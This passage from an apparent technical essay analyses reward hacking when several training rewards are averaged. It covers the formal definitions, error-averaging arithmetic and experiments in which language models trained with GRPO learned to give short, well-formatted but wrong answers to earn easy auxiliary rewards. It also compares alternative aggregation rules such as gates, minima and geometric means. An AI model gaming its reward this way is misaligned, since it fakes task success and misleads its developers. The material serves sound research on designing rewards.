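The cramped room shows how the definitions differ. The average and the designer's objective are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and the designer's value falls late in training, as Karwowski and colleagues describe. Whether the result is reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense depends on the base policy. If the base policy produced the starting rooms, worth 0.2, the final room is a large improvement, so it is not reward hacking. It would be if the base policy already produced rooms worth about 0.6 on average, as an agent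 trained on professional layouts might. But if all of that agent's rooms lay along the limit, the average would correlate negatively with the designer's value and would not qualify as a proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true improvement. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and r for the correlation,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

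The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy, and it grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on things the base policy rarely did. For example, if the base policy made one type of room a tenth of the time and the new policy made only that type, χ² would be 9.

If path and balance scores are independent and have equal variance under the base policy, their average has a correlation of 0.86 with a true objective that weights them 0.8 and 0.2. A gain of one standard deviation in the average then guarantees a real improvement only if χ² is below about 3.8. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the correlation is 0.98 and the limit rises to about 26. Wrong weights are therefore much less dangerous when the agent stays close to ordinary designs.

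Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by subtracting a penalty for the departure from the proxy reward. The table gives the true reward in four of their tasks, where higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
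| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The pandemic proxy leaves out the political damage some decisions cause, so the method can help when a proxy omits a goal as well as when it measures one badly. To use the method, the developer of a layout agent would need a reasonable base policy, such as LayoutDSL trained on existing layouts but not yet with GRPO. The method's penalty would also discourage excellent but unusual rooms.

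Laidlaw and colleagues' work changes the practical lesson of Gao and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues had tried the standard penalty, which is based on KL divergence rather than χ², and found that it acted much like stopping early. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model task, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty (16.94 against 16.81), but the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. The χ² penalty had a clearer advantage in some of their other tasks, where they penalised unusual situations as well as unusual actions. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites later findings that KL penalties on actions fail when a proxy's errors have heavy tails. The paper itself studies what happens when developers combine several scores, as they now often do, whereas Gao and colleagues optimised a single learned score.

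### What averaging does to errors

Combining several scores can make a proxy more reliable. Suppose k formulas all measure the same quality, and each has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of the errors has a variance of kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The average's error therefore has a standard deviation of

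σ / √k

With six formulas and σ = 0.2, that is 0.08, so the average gives the optimiser much less error to select for than any one formula would.

This argument is strongest for several measures of one guideline, such as three different readability formulas. It is weaker for an average of different guidelines, because averaging also shrinks the real differences between designs. Suppose the true scores on six guidelines are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the measurement errors are also independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the true scores to 0.12 and that of the errors to 0.08, so the error is still two thirds as large as the real variation.

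Shared errors cancel even less. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation becomes

σ√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With ρ = 0.3, six formulas reduce an error of 0.2 only to 0.13, and no number of formulas can reduce it below 0.11.

Because an optimiser searches for errors in the reward, it matters how hard they are to exploit. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) argues that several metrics can be harder to game than one, because they usually require different behaviour and partly conflict. Measuring something previously unmeasured also removes the pressure to neglect it. For instance, a poster generator that used oddly shaped letters to fool a text-recognition program might lose points from the aesthetic model.

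Manheim acknowledges that using several metrics offers no protection if people can exploit them all in the same way. For example, testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test. LayoutDSL's original five rewards had this weakness because a layout could satisfy all five by leaving out furniture, as the room with only a bed showed.

The argument also fails when one term is much easier to raise than the others, because an agent can raise the average by exploiting that term alone. With six equally weighted terms between 0 and 1, a loophole that lifts one score from 0.4 to 1 adds 0.1 to the composite. Equal weighting limits the effect of that loophole to a sixth of the scale, but near the Pareto front, genuine improvements may not be able to add 0.1, so the loophole can determine which design scores highest. Li, Woo and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO, in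 which the more easily earned of two rewards dominates.

### Is aggregation error a case of Goodhart's law?

In the cramped room, the scores for paths and balance were accurate throughout, yet the designer's value fell while the average rose. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The cramped room fits this definition if the average is the proxy. The average and the designer's value rise together below the limit but move in opposite directions along it. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime, a form of extremal Goodhart in which the proxy relates to the goal differently in different regions.

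However, an average can rank two finished layouts wrongly even when nobody has optimised anything. Goodhart's law concerns a measure that was good before it became a target, but the average was never good for choosing between layouts A and B. Its formula traded the guidelines off against each other at the wrong rate from the start, so it would have made the same error if a person had drawn both rooms by hand.

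Yuan and colleagues also distinguish aggregation-induced reward hacking from the conventional kind, and Li, Woo and colleagues treat it as reward hacking with a distinctive origin. Skalse and colleagues' definition covers this form because it compares only the final rankings, regardless of why they differ.

Aggregation error seems best described as a fault in the proxy, and Goodhart's law describes how optimisation can expose it. The fault lies in premise 3, because the designer would not accept the exchange rate in the averaging formula. It may stay hidden while an agent can still improve every score at once, which makes the average look trustworthy early in training. Stopping early or staying close to ordinary designs can limit the harm, as it can for other faults in a proxy. Better measurement can't limit it, because the individual scoring formulas are not at fault. In the cramped room,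 scoring paths and balance more precisely would still lead the agent to the room worth 0.52.

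## Experiments in which the average rose and the task got worse

The cramped room is an invented example, but in 2026 several groups trained real systems on combined rewards and separately measured the outcome they cared about. Most of the systems were language models, which suit this kind of test because a program can check their answers to mathematics problems. The researchers could therefore judge whether training had worked without relying on the combined reward.

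### Accuracy against format and length

Yuan and colleagues used GRPO, with groups of eight answers, to train models on 10,000 mathematics problems. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 on whether its final answer was correct, whether it followed the required format and whether its length was acceptable. They then added the three scores with equal weights, which ranks answers in the same order as their average would.

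Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the sum shows that format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The answers became much shorter, and soon most were correctly formatted but wrong.

A wrong answer with the right format and length earns 2 points. A correct answer that misses one of the two gets the same score, and only a correct answer with both earns more. As more answers in each group took this shortcut, fewer groups contained a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this "shortcut lock-in."

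They then tested the models on three sets of problems: MATH-500, AMC and the much harder AIME. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B, out of 100:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | "Overall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The paper's "Overall" score is the unweighted mean of the other three columns. When a model was trained with equal weights, this score rose by 29 points while accuracy fell by 18. That model also had a higher "Overall" score than the one trained with AMRP, the paper's method of adjusting the weights during training, although the AMRP model solved far more problems. Averaging the test scores repeats the fault in the training reward, and someone who chose a model by its "Overall" score would pick the wrong one.

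The equal-weight and adaptive runs differed only in their weights, so the weighting explains the gap between them. The results on individual tests suggest that it did harm in two ways. The means here are calculated from the paper's scores:

| Test | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Equal | 72.0 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 88.4 |
| | Adaptive | 86.6 | 93.2 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
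| AIME | Equal | 6.8 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| | Adaptive | 32.0 | 42.7 | 41.8 | 38.8 |

On AIME, the equal-weight model has a much higher mean, even though it solves about a fifth as many problems. Hard problems often need long solutions, and a solution that reaches the 3,000-token limit before its closing tags loses both the format and the length reward. Accuracy therefore conflicts with the other two rewards, and maximizing the average gives up more accuracy for them than most people would accept.

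On MATH-500, the equal-weight model scores lower even on its own average. A policy with a higher average existed, but training didn't find it. This fits the lock-in explanation and means part of the damage came from poor optimisation of the average, not from the average itself.

The size of the drop in accuracy also depended on the algorithm. With the same equal weights, accuracy fell from 55.9 before training to 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. The PPO model scored only about 55 for format and length, so it may have kept its accuracy partly because it optimised the average less successfully.

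### Why the easier reward can win

Li, Woo and colleagues define this kind of failure formally. Let J be a policy's expected combined reward and J* its expected true reward. The combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises J, there is another policy π such that

J(π_f) > J(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π)

This is narrower than hackability, because one of the two policies must be the one that a perfect optimiser would reach.

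Their mathematical model has one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. The primary reward might be for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward for a brief one. The policy can do nothing useful, which earns neither reward, or choose one of two strategies:

- **The auxiliary strategy** always earns the auxiliary reward. With probability η, it earns the primary reward as well.
- **The primary strategy** earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

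So η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how reliably a serious attempt succeeds. Write f(1,0) for the combined reward when an answer earns only the primary reward, f(0,1) when it earns only the auxiliary one, and so on. The expected combined rewards are

auxiliary strategy: ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)f(0,1)

primary strategy: ηf(1,1) + (1 − η)(ρf(1,0) + (1 − ρ)f(0,0))

The first term is the same in both. A symmetric rule, such as a plain average, gives the same result if the two rewards change places, so f(0,1) equals f(1,0). The auxiliary strategy's lead is then

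(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and one success earns more than none. Even a slightly unreliable primary strategy loses.

Suppose that ρ is 0.9 and η is 0.1, and that the designer's true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity:

| Strategy | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of a brief answer | Plain average | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
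| Auxiliary | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.550 | 0.19 |
| Primary | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The auxiliary strategy's average is higher by 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, although nine out of ten of its answers are wrong.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the auxiliary strategy from any starting probabilities. The theorem assumes that:

- the rule is symmetric, an extra success never lowers the combined reward, and one success earns more than none
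- η and ρ are both below 1
- each group has at least two answers
- every update equals its expected value, with no sampling noise.

The proof uses the fact that an answer's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises. When both rewards are available, the two strategies earn the same. Otherwise, the auxiliary strategy always earns the reward for one success, while the primary strategy earns it only some of the time. The auxiliary strategy therefore has the higher expected advantage under any current policy.

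The auxiliary strategy may not take over immediately. In one of the paper's calculations, the policy starts with a probability of 0.45 for the primary strategy, 0.05 for the auxiliary strategy and 0.5 for earning nothing. At first the primary strategy becomes more likely, because it is much better than earning nothing, and the true reward rises. Then the auxiliary strategy takes over and the true reward falls towards 0.19.

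Convergence can also be slow. In another calculation, with ρ at 0.5 and η at 0.8, the auxiliary strategy's probability takes about a million updates to reach 0.99. The theorem also keeps ρ fixed, whereas training on correctness normally makes correct answers more reliable, and the lead shrinks to zero as ρ approaches 1.

Whether the outcome counts as hacking depends on the true reward. If only the primary reward matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above 0. If the true reward is a weighted sum with weights w_P and w_A, the primary strategy is truly better by

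(1 − η)(ρw_P − w_A)

so the outcome is hacking only if ρw_P is greater than w_A. With weights that add up to 1, w_P must exceed 1/(1 + ρ). That is about 0.53 when ρ is 0.9 but 0.83 when ρ is 0.2. If serious attempts usually fail, a designer who cares somewhat more about correctness may still be better off with reliably brief answers.

### Adding one easy reward

Unlike Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, Li and colleagues' experiments include a control model trained on correctness alone, with the same data and budget. The other models differ from it only in the second reward and how the developer combines it with the first.

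In mathematics, the second reward was for an answer under 200 tokens or, in another experiment, for a negative final answer. In programming, it was for a program that ran in under 60 milliseconds or under 3 milliseconds. The table gives the share of test problems on which at least one of four attempts was correct:

| Second reward | Qwen3 model | Untrained | Correctness only | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
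| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| | 4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
| | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| | 4B | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

Adding the brevity reward shrank the average response to nine tokens, only enough for a guess. On one problem, finding the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the model trained only on correctness worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The model trained on both rewards answered 1 and showed no working.

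The negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards are deliberate loopholes. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative, and no correct program in the study finished within 3 milliseconds. These two settings show how much one worthless term can damage an average, but such a term violates premise 1 or should not be on the list.

Brevity and speed are better tests of averaging, because a developer might reasonably want both. The results are still bad, though less uniform. With the brevity reward, the larger model did better than before training but worse than when trained on correctness alone. In programming, both models did worse than before training.

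Other combinations of the same rewards often failed too. MO-GRPO reached only 0.151 and 0.217 with the brevity reward. Taking the lower of the two rewards gave 0.142 and 0.219, even though the theorem doesn't cover that rule. The rule still rewards guessing, because a correct solution of 250 tokens gets nothing while a lucky guess gets full marks. But the two goals were compatible. The paper's own method, TAG, gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, and it reached 0.581 on the larger model with an average length of 175 tokens.

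Li and colleagues found similar collapses in Llama models and in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the largest model, though, the brevity reward produced unstable behaviour instead of a consistent shortcut.

### Whether different weights would have helped

Yuan and colleagues also tried giving accuracy more weight, with fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Accuracy reached 45.9, better than the 37.5 under equal weights but still ten points below the untrained model. With these weights, a correct answer that fails the format and length tests ties with a wrong answer that passes both. If accuracy had any larger share of the weight, every correct answer would score higher than every wrong one.

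Li and colleagues went well past that point, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With the negative-answer reward, these weights prevented the collapse on the larger model (success rate 0.616) but not on the smaller one (0.040). With the brevity reward, both models still collapsed (0.202 and 0.213). Li and colleagues also tried several weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the negative-answer reward on the smaller model, and every run ended with almost entirely negative answers.

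In the paper's two-strategy model, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the primary strategy the higher expected reward whenever ρ is above about 0.11. GRPO's standardisation helps explain why such weights can still fail. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and one is negative. That attempt earns a reward equal to the auxiliary weight, and the others earn 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that attempt's advantage is 2.65 whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.5. So on problems the model can't yet solve, a small auxiliary weight doesn't weaken the training signal for the auxiliary reward.

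Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, blames a similar decline on the form of the reward. The system was a search agent whose reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

R = answer score + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × search cost − w₃ × repeated queries − w₄ × malformed tool calls

Grounding measures how much of the wording in the agent's answer appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The answer score measures how much the agent's answer overlaps with the reference answer. A wrong answer can therefore earn the grounding reward and avoid every penalty.

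At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the reference on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%, even though the training score had reached about 0.50, the grounding measure was about 88%, and the agent was making only about one query per question. At step 1,302, the run broke down, and the agent produced overlong outputs. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the breakdown returned at step 1,416, so the length limit was not the cause.

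Verma argues that new weights would only move the loophole, because each term adds reward whether or not the answer is right. The run is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the book doesn't give the training score at step 500, so one can't tell how much the score rose as accuracy fell. Adding terms together also can't fully explain the collapse, since in later tests an agent trained on the answer score alone collapsed too, with excessive tool calls. Another agent, trained on a linear sum, declined in performance but did not collapse.

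### Six reward mixtures for process diagrams

A study of process diagrams is closer to design work and partly favours equal weights. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

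- **Rules** is the average of 16 checks on the diagram's notation, such as whether every branch that splits also rejoins.
- **Readability** is the average of 15 measures of simplicity, such as the number of elements.
- **Faithfulness** is the average of 7 measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

Two of the six rewards were equal-weight averages with the same formula but separate code. A third had equal weights but gave an invalid diagram 0 instead of −1. The other three gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others. These are the scores on 105 test descriptions for models that had first learned from example diagrams. They cover valid diagrams only:

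| Training reward | Llama: rules | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid | Qwen: rules | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Equal, first version | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 | 0.876 | 0.922 | 0.584 | 101 |
| Equal, second version | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
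| Equal, no penalty | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.594 | 99 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |
| Rules × 3 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Readability × 3 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Faithfulness × 3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

With Llama, in all three cases, tripling a quality's weight led to a lower score on that quality than the second equal-weight version received. With Qwen, extra weight on readability raised readability but lowered the score on the rules, and extra weight on faithfulness lowered faithfulness. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default.

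Their results support that advice for training stability, within limits. The two equal-weight versions compute the same reward, but Llama's scores for the rules differ by 0.057 between them, so differences of that size may be due to chance in a single run. The starting point also mattered. When Llama had not first learned from examples, it scored only 0.664 for the rules and 0.546 for faithfulness with the second equal-weight version, compared with 0.867 and 0.588 with triple weight on faithfulness.

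The study also can't show that equal weights express what people want from a diagram. The Llama model trained on the reward that triples the weight on the rules scores 0.68 on that reward, while the equal-weight model scores 0.86 on it. Training had failed to maximise the tripled-weight reward, so the bad diagrams are no evidence that its weights were wrong.

Without the penalty, Qwen failed in a different way. Compared with learning from examples alone, its readability score rose by 0.157, while its scores for following the rules and for faithfulness fell by 0.119 and 0.048. These changes nearly canceled out, so the average for valid diagrams hardly changed. But many more diagrams were valid, so the average reward over the whole test rose from 0.56 to 0.75 if invalid diagrams count as 0.

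Meanwhile, the model had come to use one simple structure for every process, regardless of the description. Its scores for the rules had a standard deviation of only 0.002. The faithfulness term barely reflected the failure to follow the descriptions, so it had little influence where the designer most needed it.

A better policy was available here too, since by the same calculation the second equal-weight version would score 0.76 under the reward without the penalty. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the diagrams varied, because a model has to use different structures to produce valid diagrams for many descriptions. Llama's scores barely changed without the penalty, so this effect depends on the model.

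### Floorplans that grew too large

*Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of apartment floorplans. Space syntax is an architectural theory used to measure how easily people can reach each space from the rest of a building. In real homes, shared spaces such as living rooms tend to be the easiest to reach.

The experiment compared several training scores. One rewards how much more accessible the living room is than the other rooms, and another rewards a pattern of accessibility like that of real Chinese homes. Two measures gave the distance from real homes, the first for the typical pattern across room types and the second for the living room's advantage in accessibility. Lower is better on both. Training on the living-room score alone gave 0.0830 and 0.2855, and training on the pattern score alone gave 0.0828 and 0.2869.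 Training on their sum gave 0.0807 and 0.2754, the best result on both measures.

However, the sum raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 7.5 to 21.5. FID measures how far the visual features of generated images are from those of real ones, so a higher score means the generated plans look less like real plans.

Another experiment suggests that this failure came from a missing term in the reward rather than from adding the scores. Training on the living-room score alone raised FID to 19.6. The generator increased this score by expanding the plan. Its drawings covered on average 38% more area than the corresponding real ones, whereas before this training they had covered about 5% less. After Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for excessive area, FID fell to 8.9, and the two distances, at 0.0827 and 0.2890, were almost as good as without the penalty.

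So most of the damage came from an omission, which violates premise 5. FID measures visual similarity, not usefulness, so it is also uncertain how much worse the plans were to live in. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 15% of the original generator's plans with the oversized ones in one test, FID rose even though the average area moved closer to that of real plans.

Human judges evaluated only the version with an area penalty. They compared its plans with the original generator's for everyday use, without knowing which was which. A real-estate designer preferred the new plan in 34 of 41 clear choices, and an architecture student did so in 28 of 42. The accessibility scores seem to have reflected something people value, once the area penalty prevented the shortcut.

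### Where equal weights did little harm

Yuan and colleagues' own results include cases in which equal weights worked well. In one experiment, they trained models to follow general instructions, with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Equal weights raised all three scores. The averages were within a point of those from the adaptive method:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Adaptive weights |
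|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.9 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.8 | 81.0 | 81.6 |

They attribute this to the high correlation between the three scores. If answers that score higher on helpfulness nearly always score higher on correctness too, there is little to trade off, so the weights hardly matter, much as Dawes found for prediction. All three scores came from a single learned model, in both training and testing. An error common to all three would raise them together, so the result is good evidence that the scores stayed in balance but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

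Training Llama to answer questions with citations, using equal weights for correctness and citation quality, improved both on one set of questions. On another set, citation quality rose from 38.9 to 71.7, but correctness fell from 21.7 to 14.8.

The effect also depends on the starting model. Training with equal weights on accuracy, format and length made Qwen worse, but it raised the share of mathematics problems that DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base solved from 8.5% to 15.9%. DeepSeek had little accuracy to lose, though its score on the hardest test still fell from 0.6% to zero.

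### From language models to design agents

The language-model experiments show that a sum of individually reasonable rewards can teach a system to neglect its main task. They don't show how often this happens to agents that produce designs. The two studies closest to design provide the least clear evidence, because poor optimisation explains much of the trouble with the process diagrams and a missing reward term explains most of the trouble with the floorplans.

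The mechanism could occur in design if one guideline is easy to satisfy, another is hard, and both earn the same credit. Poster text is a likely case, because leaving plenty of whitespace is easier than fitting in every required word legibly.

But Li and colleagues' theorem depends on serious attempts still failing some of the time. A language model may never solve certain problems reliably, but a furniture agent's geometric task is simpler, and with practice it may learn to keep every path clear in almost any ordinary room. Many design scores also give partial credit for layouts that are nearly right, so the agent gets some signal before it fully succeeds. These advantages are weaker in very small rooms, where a clear path may be impossible without giving up something else.

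The reassuring result with correlated scores may not apply to design guidelines either. One model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, whereas developers usually calculate design guidelines with separate formulas. Some guidelines also conflict, as balance and pairing do in OID-PPO.

The systems also differ in training. The slide generator and Deganutti and colleagues' system use variants of GRPO, the algorithm with the worst losses in Yuan and colleagues' comparison. OID-PPO uses PPO, which had much smaller losses. OID-PPO also learns from scratch, so it has no earlier skill to lose, and the effect of a bad reward would show up only in comparison with an agent trained on a better reward.

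That comparison is harder to make for rooms than for mathematics because no single guideline is equivalent to a correct answer. A developer therefore can't train a control on the most important term alone. They could instead remove the guideline that seems easiest to exploit, retrain with the same budget, and ask designers to compare the two sets of rooms without knowing which is which. If the designers preferred the rooms from the shorter list, the extra guideline would be making the rooms worse, even if it raised the original agent's average.

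## Other ways to combine guidelines

A developer who dislikes the trade-offs in an average can keep the guidelines and change how their scores combine. Most of the alternatives drop all or part of premise 3, which holds that guidelines trade off at one constant rate. Two rooms show the difference. Each has six scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.8, but the uneven room has five scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05, while the even room scores 0.8 on everything:

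| Rule | Uneven room | Even room |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average, but 0 if any score is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Priority order, weak guideline first | Loses | Wins |
| Priority order, any other guideline first | Wins | Loses |

### Hard limits and gates

A gate makes some guidelines compulsory:

R = the average, if every compulsory score reaches its threshold

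R = a fixed low value, otherwise

A guideline can be a gate that every design must pass, so a high score on other guidelines can't compensate for failing it. In the OID-PPO bedroom, a gate requiring every piece to be reachable would stop the agent from turning the bed across the only route to the armchair, however much that improved visibility. Gates suit requirements that a design either meets or doesn't, such as a clear doorway. The average still applies among designs that pass, and so does premise 3.

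The main drawback is that all of an agent's attempts in a cramped room may fail the gate, and if they earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from them under GRPO. A developer can avoid this by giving worse failures lower rewards. If the average runs from −1 to 1, a failing room could earn −1 minus the share of its furniture that nobody can reach. Every failing room would still score below every passing one, but the agent would earn more for unblocking a chair.

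*CONCUR* (2026) describes a related approach, constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one reward subject to a constraint on another. If the constraint applies to the expected score, an agent can satisfy it on average while still producing some unusable rooms. Li and colleagues adapted a published version that adjusts the penalty for breaking the constraint as training proceeds. However, with the brevity reward, its success rates on their two main models were 0.140 and 0.222, almost the same as with a plain average.

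### The minimum

A stricter rule scores a design by its worst guideline:

R = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

This removes compensation entirely. It also selects the desk halfway between the window and the shelves, which no weighted sum would choose.

If the reward is the minimum of the six guideline scores, five of the guidelines usually have no effect. A room that scores 0.5 on everything ties with a room that scores 0.5 on one guideline and 1 on the rest, although the second room is better. Deganutti and colleagues rejected the minimum for graphic design because of this problem.

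The rule also depends heavily on a common scale (premise 2). Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, OID-PPO's pathway term gives only 0.22 to a room where every piece is reachable and half a diagonal from the door, which would often be the lowest of the six scores. An agent trained on the minimum would then spend most of its effort moving furniture away from the door.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, taking the minimum failed with the brevity reward and gave mixed results with the reward for negative answers. With the latter, the smaller model's success rate was 0.387, well above its result with the plain average, but the larger model's fell to 0.051.

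### The geometric mean

The geometric mean lies between the average and the minimum:

R = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ)^(1/k)

Under this rule, the effect of a change depends on the ratio of the new score to the old, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. In the uneven room, a small rise in the score of 0.05 counts 19 times as much as the same rise in one of the scores of 0.95.

*C-MORAL* (2026), which trains a language model to modify molecules, uses the geometric mean because it approximates the minimum while still responding to every score. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean to rank lists of recommendations, but warns that this guarantees neither an improvement on every objective nor a Pareto-optimal result.

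A score of 0 on any guideline makes the whole product 0, so a design that fails one guideline completely ties with a design that fails all six. *OneTrans-GSR* avoids this by replacing very low scores with a small positive floor. However, it first rescales each objective so that the worst list in the group scores 0 and the best scores almost 1. If a slide generator did the same, and font scores in a group ran only from 0.98 to 1, the slide with 0.98 would drop to the floor. With six equally weighted terms and a floor of 0.01, that slide could earn at most 0.46, even though no reader would notice its fault.

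The geometric mean drops only part of premise 3. Its logarithm is

ln R = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₖ) / k

so it ranks designs exactly as a sum of curves would. The exchange rate now depends on the levels of the two scores being traded, but not on any other guideline. If a bed blocks the way to a wardrobe, clear space in front of the wardrobe still counts relative to visual balance just as it did before.

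### The Human Development Index's change of formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) made the same change in 2010 to its Human Development Index, which ranks countries on health, education and income. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two formulas:

old index = (health + education + income) / 3

new index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, argued in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* that a country should care more about improving health just after an HIV epidemic than before it, but that the average gives better health the same value in both cases.

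The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs that followed. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country, the amount was $0.51. In the richest country it was over 17,000 times as much, although income there was only 460 times as high. A policy that shortened Zimbabwean lives by a year and raised annual income per person by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's index score.

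The formula shows where such a low figure comes from. The index uses the logarithm of income, so with income Y and life expectancy L, the value of one more year under the geometric mean is about

Y × ln(Y / lowest income on the scale) / (L − lowest life expectancy on the scale)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set those two minimums at $100 and 20 years. For Benin, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, the geometric mean values an extra year of life at about $340, while an average of the same three scores would value it at $388. If Benin's income were $110, the geometric mean would value that year at 26 cents and the average at $11.20. The geometric mean's value would be so low because income would be close to its minimum, where even a tiny increase would multiply the income score.

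Rodríguez replied that the index measures people's capabilities, not their welfare, and that extra income expands capabilities far more in poor countries. He noted that the new formula lowered Africa's score only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, published by NYU DRI (2010), Ravallion agreed that perfect substitutability had been a dubious feature of the old index, but argued that the new formula had brought new problems.

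Both sides can be right, because a formula can leave the ranking of existing countries almost unchanged and still imply absurd trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs, while the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings. The trade-offs matter more for a reward, because an agent can keep making any exchange that raises its score.

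A developer who uses a geometric mean needs to choose the bottom of each scale carefully. Adding the same constant to every room's score on one guideline can change how a geometric mean ranks the rooms, but not how an average ranks them. OID-PPO's alignment term has a stated range of −1 to 1 but never falls below 0. If the developer rescales the stated range to run from 0 to 1, a room with the worst possible alignment scores 0.5 on that term, which lowers its geometric mean by only 11%. If the developer rescales the attainable range instead, the same room scores 0 for alignment and therefore 0 overall.

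UNDP still uses the geometric mean, but within education it averages the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect. It argues that progress on one can reasonably make up for a shortfall on the other, since many countries whose adults had little schooling are now trying to educate every child. A reward could combine design guidelines the same way, by averaging them within groups where strength on one can sensibly offset weakness on another, and using a stricter rule between groups.

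### Putting guidelines in order of priority

Under a lexicographic rule, each guideline matters only when options tie on every guideline ranked above it, so no gain on a lower guideline can make up for a loss on a higher one. The designer has to rank the guidelines but doesn't need to assign them numerical weights.

The rule is the opposite extreme from averaging. If reachability comes first, a room that scores 0.801 for it ranks above a room that scores 0.800, however the two score on the other guidelines. When scores vary continuously, exact ties are rare, so the lower guidelines have almost no influence and premise 4 fails for them. Rounding the scores or treating all scores above a threshold as equal creates more ties, which lets the lower guidelines influence the ranking again.

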